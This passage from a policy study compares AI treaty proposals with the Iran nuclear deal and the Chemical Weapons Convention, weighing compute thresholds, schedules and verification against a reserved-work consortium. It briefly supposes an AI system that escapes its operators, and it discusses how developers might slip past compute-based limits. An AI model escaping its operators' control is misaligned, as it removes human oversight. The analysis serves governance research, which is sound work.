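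Neither the limit on enrichment level nor the limit on stock was enough alone. With both in place, if Iran had enriched its whole permitted stock to 90%, it would have had less than 8 kg, a little over a quarter of one significant quantity. With only the stock limit, it could have held 203 kg of uranium at 60%, which contains nearly five significant quantities. With only the level limit, it could have lawfully collected 740 kg at 3.67%, enough for one bomb if enriched further, and then kept collecting until it had enough for ten.

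The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), Iran kept to the deal at first and then reduced its compliance as the sanctions intensified. It exceeded both limits in 2019 and enriched uranium to 20% and then 60% in 2021. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* reports that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's measure if enriched further. This is consistent with the uranium-235 content of the stock, which at 60% is about 265 kg, or 10.6 significant quantities. A plant of the size the deal allowed could have enriched all of it to 90% in a little over three months.

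Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants that month, and Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since. The stock of uranium enriched to 60% probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and Iranian officials say the country no longer enriches uranium. Iran had declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA still didn't know exactly where this plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to a confidential agency report quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA's board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September for not complying with its obligations (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

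While inspectors had access, there was little room to dispute how far Iran had exceeded the limit. A treaty that reserved AI able to "meaningfully" automate research could not set such a clear limit. But a clear limit did not ensure compliance, and since June 2025 nobody outside Iran has been able to measure its uranium stock. The uranium's enrichment level is still definite, but inspectors need access to the uranium to measure it.

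### Training compute as the equivalent of separative work

*Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, proposes controlling advanced AI chips much as countries control weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. The comparison is fairly good with respect to supply. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) said control was possible because atomic energy needs uranium, and admitted that the problem would have been vastly harder if clay or iron had worked instead. Frontier training similarly needs tens of thousands of chips that are difficult to make. But as algorithms improve, a dangerous training run may need only widely available hardware.

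The comparison is less useful for deciding where to put the line, because a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. Training compute, the number of operations chips perform, corresponds to the 193 units of separative work that centrifuges perform. Both measure effort, whereas the 90% enrichment level describes the product and so has no counterpart in a compute limit.

For uranium, the formula for V(x) sets a fixed relation between effort and product. A better centrifuge performs more units of separative work a year, but 1 kg at 90% still takes 193 units if the feed and waste stay the same. In AI, the effort needed for a given ability may fall threefold a year or faster. If the effort needed to enrich uranium fell that fast, the 193 units would shrink to less than one within five years, and a country could make enough material for a bomb with a few centrifuges. This is why MIRI's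 limit has to fall over time, while the 20% boundary for uranium can stay where it is.

Technology made separative work cheaper. The wartime plants at Oak Ridge were huge and used enormous amounts of electricity, but the consultants warned that this was "not a law of nature". Modern centrifuges need roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that gaseous diffusion used for the same work, so a plant can fit inside a mountain. Enrichment became much easier to hide, but the definition of weapons-grade uranium didn't change. AI regulators have to deal with forbidden training runs becoming easier to hide and also with the limit on the number of operations going out of date.

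### What an inspector can learn from the product

Inspectors can wipe dust off the equipment in an enrichment plant and measure how far the uranium in it has been enriched, without relying on the operator's records. In early 2023 they found particles enriched to 83.7% at Iran's Fordow plant, which was supposed to produce nothing above 60%. Iran said the particles came from unintended fluctuations, and the inspectors could examine that explanation because they had the samples.

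An inspector can count a model's parameters from its weights but can't tell how much text it was trained on, so the weights aren't enough to work out the training compute. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens and a hundredth of that on 150 billion, but the two files are the same size. Under the MIRI draft, only the longer run would have needed approval. To tell the two apart, inspectors would need records from the developer or the chips. They could also test the models, since the longer run should produce a much better one, but that would measure ability rather than compute.

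A capability threshold is therefore the closer equivalent of an enrichment limit, but capability is harder to measure precisely. Competent laboratories that analyse the same uranium sample get nearly the same percentage, whereas GPT-6 Astra's score on the same puzzle games depended heavily on the harness.

Physics also largely determines how enriched uranium must be for a bomb. In eighty years nobody has found a way to make a uranium bomb from ordinary reactor fuel, although the history of plutonium shows that people can put a line based on physics in the wrong place too. For AI, nobody knows how capable a model has to be before it could cause a catastrophe, and there may be several danger points. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, observe that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack. They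 see no similar plateau for AI. If they are right, a treaty that reserved today's most worrying abilities would have to add others later, and countries would have more to gain each time by breaking it.

They also think that one country can verify nuclear developments by itself more easily than AI developments, and that controlling the nuclear supply chain disrupts ordinary industry less. Both points count against copying the nuclear arrangements directly. A hospital can use tracers without owning an enrichment plant, but a company that runs AI models for its customers may own the same kind of chips as one that trains a reserved model.

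### Limits based on warning time

A stockpile limit can't work for models as it does for uranium. A bomb uses up its material, so a 300 kg cap limits what can be built, but anyone with one copy of a model's weights can make a thousand more at almost no cost. Hardware is easier to ration. MIRI's allowance of sixteen unmonitored chips works like the Iran deal's limit on centrifuges, since both limit how fast someone could secretly cross the line.

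The purpose of the Iran deal's limits may be more useful to an AI treaty than the limits themselves. The deal limited Iran to 300 kg of uranium enriched to at most 3.67%, but uranium doesn't become dangerous at either number. American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, so that other countries would have time to respond. MIRI chose its threshold of sixteen chips in much the same way, since sixteen chips would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

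Wasil and colleagues conclude from five arms control and export control arrangements that AI agreements will need to adapt quickly to technical change. A treaty could do this by writing the warning time into its text and having its agency calculate each year how many chips and operations that allows. The limits would then fall as algorithms improved without governments having to renegotiate them, though governments would still argue about how fast algorithms were improving.

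Any estimate of warning time has to start from what an outside developer already has. A country with a plant of the size the Iran deal allowed needs thirteen months to make enough material for a bomb from natural uranium, but only nine days if it has a stock already enriched to 60%. MIRI's figure of two years likewise applies to a developer who starts from nothing. The draft lets everyone keep existing open-weight models, and sixteen H100s could give one of them 10^23 FLOP of further training, the most the draft permits, in about ten weeks. If that much post-training is enough to give a strong existing model a dangerous ability, the draft provides at most ten weeks of warning.

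## The Chemical Weapons Convention: schedules and permitted quantities

The Iran deal could set its limits in percentages and kilograms because it dealt with a single element. Chemical weapons have no common ingredient, thousands of ordinary products are poisonous, and chemists keep making new ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, in force since 1997, therefore combines a general ban on chemical weapons with three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that countries must declare and open to inspection. The convention has 193 members, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the inspections.

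### A ban that depends on purpose and quantity

Under the Convention, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This rule is known as the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical attack.

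Chlorine, which armies used in the First World War, isn't on any of the three lists. A waterworks may keep tonnes of it to disinfect drinking water, but the same chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon. The quantity test helps because inspectors can't see intentions. A laboratory that tests gas masks can explain having a few grams of nerve agent but not ten tonnes.

OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". If they did, anyone who invented an unlisted poison could lawfully stockpile it. Listing a chemical also does not make it illegal. Schedule 1, for example, includes a nitrogen mustard that was one of the first cancer drugs.

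The general ban would be weak without the lists. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the 1972 convention on biological weapons also has a general ban but no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme.

### The three schedules

Schedule 1 covers nerve agents, mustard gas and other chemicals with little or no peaceful use, along with ingredients that need only one more step to become them. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make on a large scale, such as phosgene, a First World War chemical weapon now used to make plastics.

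A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine or protection. The other schedules have no ceiling, but a plant must be declared above one quantity and is open to routine inspection above a higher one.

| Chemicals | Declaration above | Inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: BZ, a drug that incapacitates people | 1 kg a year | 10 kg a year |
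| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: ingredients | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The last row covers plants that make none of the listed chemicals. According to UK government guidance (2016), these plants matter because they are versatile enough to make other chemicals. The equivalent for AI would be to declare every large data centre, whatever its owner uses it for.

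### The single small-scale facility

A country that makes Schedule 1 chemicals must normally make them at one small plant, called the single small-scale facility. The rules, as published by India's National Authority CWC, cap each reaction vessel at 100 litres and the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres at 500 litres. Production lines must run in batches instead of continuously. The government must give the OPCW a new plant's exact location, an inventory of its equipment and detailed diagrams at least 180 days before it opens. It must also give 180 days' notice of changes and report each year what the plant made and what it will make next. Inspectors visit the plant and monitor it with instruments between visits.

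There are three exceptions. One other facility may make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes. Approved research, medical and pharmaceutical facilities may each make between 100 g and 10 kg a year. Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for those three purposes don't have to declare anything. A hundred grams is far too little to use on a battlefield, but much more than is needed for an assassination. The allowance reflects the main aim of the negotiators in the 1980s, which was to prevent chemical warfare between states.

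The Convention's rules for a small facility are a good model for a consortium's laboratory. A treaty could name the site, cap the speed of its chips as the Convention caps the volume of the vessels, and require approval between training runs. Because of the cap on vessels, even a government that expelled the inspectors could make poison at the facility only slowly. A cap on chips would likewise give the world some warning if a consortium's managers or host government broke the rules. The Multinational AGI Consortium proposed in 2023 has no such cap.

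But the Convention lets every member have its own small facility, so it is a better example of how to confine dangerous work to a known place than of how to reserve it for a single international body. Theft is also a much greater danger for AI because models, unlike chemicals, can be copied.

### How countries change a schedule

Amending the Convention itself requires a special conference at which no country votes against the change, followed by ratification. Changing a schedule is easier. Any member may send a proposal to the OPCW's director-general, who has 60 days to assess it. The 41-member Executive Council must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If the council recommends the change and no country objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days after members are notified. An uncontested change can therefore take about 360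 days.

If a country objects to a change, all the members decide at their next annual conference, by a two-thirds majority if they can't reach consensus. So one country can delay a change but can't veto it. This rule is better than the one in the MIRI draft, under which either the United States or China could block a lower training limit indefinitely.

### The Novichok agents

The Soviet Union developed the Novichok family of nerve agents during the Cold War. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) recounts that Western governments knew of them by the 1990s but left them off the original schedules to avoid revealing how they knew or drawing attention to a new class of weapon. A former Soviet chemist published what he said were their structures about ten years before one was used in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 to poison the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal and his daughter.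 A woman in a nearby town later died after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

| Date | Event | Months since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose listing two Novichok families | 7 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the proposal | 10 |
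| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 13 |
| 27 November 2019 | The annual conference approves it, together with a Russian proposal | 21 |
| 7 June 2020 | The new entries take effect | 27 |

OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) gives the date of the proposal. The resulting change to the schedules was the first since the Convention took effect, according to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). Without Russia's objection, the new entries could have taken effect in October 2019, about eight months earlier than they did.

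The two sides disagreed about how widely to draw the line. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, explains that each family in the joint proposal has a fixed core with four variable parts, which can be chains of up to ten carbon atoms. Counting only the simpler variants, each of two parts has 880 possible forms and the other two together have 386,760, so one family contains

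880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10^11

possible molecules. Russia's version of the same two families covered seven. It argued that the broad definition might include substances of fairly low toxicity. That was probably true but did little harm, because the OPCW's scientific advisers had found no commercial use for any of the families they reviewed.

The council rejected Russia's own five-part package because members disagreed on whether the fifth part met the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia later dropped that part, and the conference approved the other four by consensus, including one that covered a different class of poisons, which the United States had studied during the Cold War. After Russia's objection, the two sides thus reached a compromise in which each got some of the other's chemicals listed. Rivals in an AI treaty might similarly trade limits on each other's favoured techniques.

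In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz warned that the new entries, which had not yet taken effect, left gaps. The conference had listed only one member of one Novichok family and had left out a related family. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with an unlisted agent that combined features of two of the new entries and may well have belonged to the missing family. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete.

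### What the delay would mean for AI

The 2018 proposal took 600 days to take effect. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a fixed amount of training compute would be 3^(600/365), or about six, times as effective after 600 days. At sixteenfold a year, it would be about 95 times as effective. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design regulations.

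The delay is tolerable under the Convention because the general ban applies in the meantime. Using a Novichok agent as a weapon was illegal before any country proposed listing it. Once the agents were listed, countries also had to declare their work on them and accept inspections, under the rules that already applied to other Schedule 1 chemicals (OPCW 2020). A general ban on dangerous AI would offer less protection during such a delay, because it would often be unclear whether a system breached the ban until it had done harm. An AI agency would therefore need the power to list something immediately, as in the MIRI draft, but two-thirds of its council should be enough to confirm the entry.

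If the rule took effect immediately, people also couldn't use the notice period to avoid it. Countries didn't have to declare Novichok facilities they had dismantled before the new entries took effect. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the centre where former Soviet scientists say the agents originated. With six months' notice, an AI developer could finish a training run and distribute the model.

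Listing a danger also publicises it, which is partly why Western governments kept quiet about Novichoks in 1993. Listing a newly discovered training method would show every outside developer that it works. MIRI's list of approved techniques avoids this problem because it doesn't name the forbidden ones.

### A general ban with AI schedules

Several published drafts already combine a general ban with numerical limits. Article I of the MIRI agreement prohibits developing or deploying superintelligence, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains, and later articles set limits on training and chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that such numbers might stay out of the treaty itself, much as countries settle the details of nuclear inspections separately with the IAEA. Their division of research into controlled and prohibited work is the closest these drafts come to a pair of schedules. Miotti's draft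 treaty also combines a general ban on human-level AI with numerical thresholds, but it leaves rules based on benchmark scores, fields of use or dangerous abilities to individual countries.

A treaty that followed the Convention more closely would set separate quantities for different kinds of AI work. The entries and numbers here are only illustrations.

| Schedule | Work it lists | Rule for outside developers |
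|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holding copies of the consortium's secret models; training models to design pathogens | Forbidden, except for small approved safety studies |
| 2 | Training on hacking tasks or on the genomes of viruses that infect people | Declare above 10^22 FLOP, accept inspection above 10^23 |
| 3 | Training general-purpose models | Declare above 10^25 FLOP, accept inspection above 10^26 |
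| None | All other AI work | Declare large data centres |

The general ban would forbid developers outside the consortium from building any system with a reserved ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers without human help, even if none of these schedules covered that system.

The schedules could separate the hacking model from the weather model in the earlier example. At 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the hacking model would be open to inspection, while the larger weather model would need no declaration of its own. The difficult case is a general model that learns to hack while being trained to program. Suppose its training run takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP and 2% of that is practice on hacking tasks. That practice alone takes 10^23 FLOP, which is the threshold for inspections.

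Under the Convention, a plant generally doesn't have to declare a mixture with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 chemical, unless the total weight and the ease of recovering the chemical make it a risk. An AI treaty could similarly base its rule on how much of a training run uses listed data and how easily someone could bring out the dangerous ability with fine-tuning. But developers would have to label their training data, and ordinary programming exercises also teach skills that help with hacking.

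### Whether purpose is the right test for AI

The general purpose criterion works well for chemicals because a poison is normally a weapon only when someone means to use it as one. It would also suit the deliberate misuse of AI, but would work much less well for loss of control, because a company that intends only to sell office software could still build a system that escapes its operators. To guard against loss of control, the general ban should depend on what a system can do, regardless of what its developer intends.

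The quantity part of the criterion is easier to apply to AI. An outside developer would declare the purpose of a planned training run, and inspectors would compare its compute with that of similar projects. For large protein models, a reasonable reference is ESM3, which slightly exceeds the 10^24 FLOP limit. A company that wanted 10^27 FLOP for a protein model would have to explain why it needed about a thousand times as much. Inspectors can make this check before training, but it helps little with general-purpose models, because their developers can find a use for almost any amount of compute.

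*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* notes a related difference, which is that more powerful AI is both more useful and more dangerous. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) compare AI to electricity, an all-purpose technology that is hard to control. The drafters of Schedule 1 could define its entries broadly because the chemicals had little or no peaceful use. An equally broad entry for a training method would probably cover a great deal of commercial work.

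### Copies and methods without a formula

The Convention's small allowances depend on small quantities staying small. Ten laboratories that each make 99 g of a nerve agent together have less than a kilogram. But if one exempt laboratory trains a dangerous model, the other nine can copy it, so an AI treaty has to limit the computation used for training rather than the number of copies. It also can't safely exempt small training runs that start from a reserved model, as s1 showed.

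Training methods are harder to list than chemicals. A molecule has a definite structure, so a chemist can tell whether it belongs to a listed family even if nobody has ever made it. Kelle reports that officials without a chemistry background find even this difficult, and describes software that could help them. A training method has no comparable structure. If a schedule listed "reinforcement learning on research tasks", a developer could have one model attempt the tasks, keep its successful attempts, and train a second model to imitate them. The second model would gain much of the same ability, but the developer could argue that imitation isn't reinforcement learning. A broader entry covering any training on successful attempts would also cover many harmless products.

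Schedules would work better for things with a fixed identity. An inspector can recognise an exact copy of a listed model by comparing files, but a little further training would change every file enough to defeat a simple comparison. A virus's genome is a definite sequence of letters, and inspectors can identify close relatives by how much of the sequence they share. A schedule could therefore name the viruses whose genomes outside developers may not use to train large biological models, and inspectors could search the training data for those genomes before training began. Evo 2's developers voluntarily made a similar exclusion, so such a rule is practical for at least some useful models.

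## What the cases share and where they differ

A rule based on a list of virus genomes would distinguish between two biology models of equal size if only one had trained on dangerous viruses. Most of the AI proposals can't make that distinction because they start from the amount of computation. Applying the proposals' rules to the same models shows most clearly how they differ.

### The five test models

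The table assumes an outside developer builds each model after the rules take effect. "Reserved" means outside developers may not do the work, even if the proposal has no consortium to do it. The fine-tuned model starts from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 and learns from a consortium model trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The last row uses the same Llama model unchanged. For Plan A, the table covers 2030 to 2035, because nobody may start a training run in 2029.

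| Model | MAGIC | *A Narrow Path* | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues | Forethought | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Reserved | Licensed | Licensed | Reserved | Permitted | Permitted if public |
| DeepSeek-R1, 4 × 10^24 | Reserved | Licensed | Permitted | Reserved | Permitted | Permitted if public |
| Small model fine-tuned on a consortium model's outputs, 10^19 | Permitted | Licensed | Reserved | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
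| Biology model, 2 × 10^24 | Reserved | Licensed | Permitted | Reserved, with exceptions | Permitted | Permitted |
| Permitted model with 1,000 times its usual inference-time compute | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The proposals agree only on the last row. They all treat R1 and the biology model almost the same, although R1 holds conversations and writes programs while the biology model works only with DNA. Their training runs differ by a factor of two, which is too little for most of these rules to separate them. MAGIC reserves the biology model even though Hausenloy and colleagues promise to leave narrow systems alone, but the agency that Scher and colleagues propose could make an exception for it.

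Forethought permits all five models because none reaches 10^27 FLOP. Its capability test would affect only a sixth, larger model.

*A Narrow Path* requires the most licences, partly because of its rules on speed. R1 took less than half the 10^25 FLOP at which training needs a licence under the plan, but Koopmanschap and Barten also list a licensing threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s. At 40% of that speed, R1 would take more than three years to train and the biology model about 19 months. A developer who wanted to finish much sooner would need a faster cluster and a licence for it. Aguirre sets this threshold ten times higher, so a developer could train R1 below it in under four months.

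The same arithmetic makes one table cell misleading. *A Narrow Path* would license the general model, but in practice the model is close to reserved, because a single cluster at the plan's upper speed limit would need about four years to train it.

The results are strangest for the fine-tuned model. Aguirre would reserve it because he adds the teacher's 2 × 10^27 FLOP to its total, yet he would permit R1, which took 400,000 times as much computation as the fine-tuning. *A Narrow Path* requires a licence if the fine-tuning makes the model more capable, which the developer may not know until afterwards. The other proposals have no rule that depends on the teacher, and the fine-tuning's 10^19 FLOP is a thousandth of the smallest amount that Scher and colleagues would require anyone to report.

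Whether R1 would be legal also depends on when DeepSeek trained it, because Scher and colleagues would let people keep copies they had downloaded before the agreement. They put R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek started from, at about 3 × 10^24. These figures are rounded, but they suggest that turning V3 into R1 took several times the 10^23 FLOP allowed for post-training. A company that lawfully owned V3 when the agreement began probably wouldn't have been allowed to turn it into R1.

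Aguirre's rules permit R1 only if the compute used to train R1 itself is all that counts. If DeepSeek also trained R1 on American models' answers, as American agencies allege, just one of those models being above 10^25 FLOP would be enough to require registration.

Extra inference makes no difference in the table because a thousandfold increase is still tiny compared with training compute. A 500-token answer from the Llama model takes about 8 × 10^12 FLOP. A thousand times that is 8 × 10^15 FLOP, which one H100 running at a tenth of its rated speed can do in about 80 seconds. Even Aguirre's total, which includes inference, hardly changes.

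Serving many users can push a company over a limit on computing speed. If a company that normally serves its customers with 20 H100s wanted to give all of them a thousand times as much computation, it would need 20,000, with a combined speed of about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That is twice what *A Narrow Path* allows in one cluster and a fifth of what Aguirre allows. A company could therefore exceed one of the limits by offering better help with homework, even though a hacker who needs one very good answer would stay far below both.

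Scher and colleagues would let their agency restrict the connections between chips, since training currently needs much more communication between chips than inference does. This would help enforce the training limit but wouldn't stop a model from reasoning for longer. They acknowledge that reasoning models may be an early sign that large training runs are becoming less important. They think the agreement would probably still be sufficient if governments adopted it soon.

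Under Forethought's draft, extra inference could move a model across the line. The project might approve a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP because tests show that the model can't meaningfully automate AI research, but the same model might be able to do so with a thousand times more computation for each question.

### Four points of comparison

The next table covers all the cases. For the two arms control regimes, the third column shows whether an inspector can apply the measure before anyone has made the forbidden product.

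| Case | Measure | Known in advance? | Direction over time | Who may move the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Training compute | Yes | Down | MAGIC |
| *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre | Training compute, speed, kinds of AI | Compute and speed only | Either way (Aguirre) | An agency together with member states (Aguirre) |
| Scher and colleagues | Training compute, chips, techniques | Yes | Mainly down | The United States and China together |
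| Forethought | Training compute, then ability | Compute only | Either way | The United States |
| Plan A | Ability, pace, openness | Partly | Pauses, then up | Member states |
| US model-weight rule | Compute needed to match the best open-weight model | Yes, by estimate | Up | The Commerce Department |
| Ban on distilled models | Origin of the training data | If inspectors see the data | Wider with each reserved model | The consortium, by choosing what to reserve |
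| Atomic plan of 1946 | Activity and material | Yes | Either way | Left open |
| Iran deal | Enrichment level and stock | No, inspectors measure the product | Fixed for 15 years | The parties |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Purpose, substance, quantity | Substance and quantity | Mostly wider | Member states, by two-thirds if they disagree |

In the AI cases, an inspector can know only the inputs in advance, such as operations, chips, techniques and data. Scher and colleagues would limit training by compute, though they would prefer to limit it by what the finished system can do.

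They cite two treaties as precedents for numerical caps: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the displacement of warships, and a 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Both support using numbers, which leave less to argue about than a word like "meaningfully", but they are weaker precedents for a limit on compute. Displacement and explosive yield describe the weapon itself. A naval architect can also calculate a ship's displacement from the drawings, so the negotiators of 1922 had a measure that was close to what they feared and that they could apply before construction. None of the AI proposals has such a measure. The nearest equivalent among the other cases is a chemical's structure, which a chemist can check against a list before anyone makes the substance.

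The direction of a line matters most when the people in charge do nothing, through neglect or disagreement. Fixed limits on training compute then become looser every year, though the list of approved techniques in the draft by Scher and colleagues slows this. The American model-weight rule would have loosened even faster as developers published stronger models. By contrast, the chemical convention's general ban covers new poisons without any update, and a ban on distilled models automatically covers those distilled from each new reserved model.

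The cases also differ in how many governments have to agree. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may join the United States and China on their council, but each new member would have a veto. They say the agreement stays more flexible if fewer parties have to approve changes. Astral Codex Ten calls the joint regime between the United States and China the linchpin of Plan A. Neither country could set a faster pace for long without losing the other's cooperation.

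MAGIC would have fewer competitors each time it lowered the limit it sets for outside developers, and Hausenloy and colleagues describe no way for a developer to appeal a reduction it thinks is unnecessary. A consortium that could reserve its own models and everything distilled from them would have a similar power to reduce competition.

### Atomic and chemical models

MAGIC, *A Narrow Path* and Forethought's project resemble the atomic plan of 1946 because each puts the dangerous work in one institution and leaves safer work to everyone else. MAGIC is the closest of the three. Hausenloy and colleagues want one highly secure facility, though they would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories. That network would still fit the atomic model as long as one institution ran all the laboratories, whereas under the chemical convention each country runs its own small facility.

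Forethought's project has the structure of the 1946 authority, including its power to license outsiders, but the United States would control it. A government outside the founding group could reasonably see it as an American monopoly with foreign shareholders.

The draft by Scher and colleagues is closer to the chemical model, with its general ban and numerical limits. It gives no institution an exclusive right to do the forbidden work, and its inspections of suspected sites also follow the chemical convention. But the convention allows a large stock of chlorine for a peaceful purpose, while the draft forbids unauthorised training runs above its limit whatever their purpose. In this respect the draft is more like the 1946 plan.

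Scher and colleagues draw a second line, between members and non-members. Only members may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. This gives states a reason to join, but it means a data centre that would be lawful in a member state could be forbidden in a non-member state, however its owner used it.

Aguirre's tiers work somewhat like the chemical schedules, in that more dangerous systems carry stricter duties and no laboratory is exempt. His choice of the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model fits this comparison, because the agency's inspections are closer to the chemical convention than to the monopoly proposed in 1946.

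Plan A also fits the chemical model, since many countries do the work under common rules and declare their equipment. But the chemical convention aims to keep chemical weapons out of use permanently, whereas Plan A is a schedule for reaching superintelligence slowly, and its strictest limits are meant to be temporary.

### What the published reviews add

Two reviews of proposals provide a check on this selection. Scholefield and colleagues cover proposals published from 2023 onwards, and Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight. Four of those eight specify compute limits, and three of the four are cases here. The fourth, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would prohibit training above 10^25 FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues also list PauseAI's threshold and a proposal by Robert Trager and co-authors to certify whole countries and restrict trade in AI products with those that fail.

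The table combines the two tallies. Its last column shows how many H100s, running at 40% of their rated speed, would reach the prohibition threshold in six months.

| Proposal | Oversight starts at | Outside developers barred above | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilge | None listed | 10^23 FLOP | 16 |
| Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | 10^21 | 10^24 | 160 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | 160 |
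| Trager and co-authors | 10^24 | None listed | |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | None listed | |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None listed | 10^25 | 1,600 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 | 10^27 | 160,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | 160,000 |

The limit of 10^25 FLOP would reserve the general model and leave R1, the biology model and the fine-tuned model open, which none of the six proposals in the first table would do. Someone who worries mainly about the very largest general models might therefore prefer it to any of those proposals. The limit would still have to be lowered regularly, because if algorithms improve threefold a year, a run at the limit could match the general model after about three and a half years.

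The prohibitions in this table differ by a factor of 10,000, but they come from fewer independent sources than it seems. Miotti helped to write MAGIC, *A Narrow Path* and the draft treaty. Bilge, whose own treaty has the lowest limit, also co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, which has one of the two highest. The reviews aren't fully independent either. Barten worked on both, and Koopmanschap co-wrote the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Because of this overlap, agreement between the figures is weak evidence that a particular number is right.

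This selection favours proposals that forbid something, whereas many in the first review only require oversight. Scholefield and colleagues themselves recommend a treaty with audits and a power to pause development, with no exemption for an international institute. Government safety institutes would set and revise the threshold. A selection meant to represent AI treaties in general would need more proposals like theirs, but the emphasis on prohibitions is reasonable for a study of exclusive rights.

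Koopmanschap and Barten examine how small a facility can be before each method of enforcement fails, and conclude that the search for hidden facilities fails first. Their figure of about 10,000 H100s for satellite detection assumes that nobody hides the cluster. If someone does, inspectors can't rule out even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000. Only a training run that reached either of the two 10^27 FLOP prohibitions within six months would need more chips than that, and both proposals' speed limits would forbid such a cluster anyway. Enforcing the lower limits therefore depends on knowing who has the chips.

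Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced only 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think about a million might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search. A million H100s in one cluster would reach 10^27 FLOP in about a month. The missing chips are almost certainly scattered among many owners, so this is an upper bound on a hidden project's computing power.

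Neither tally includes a relative limit. Thomas Larsen's notes on further work for *Plan A* mention one, in an option called "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. An international project would develop frontier AI, and regulators would keep all other projects substantially behind it in capabilities. Whether regulators reserved R1, or any other model in the first table, would depend on how good the consortium's best model was at the time.
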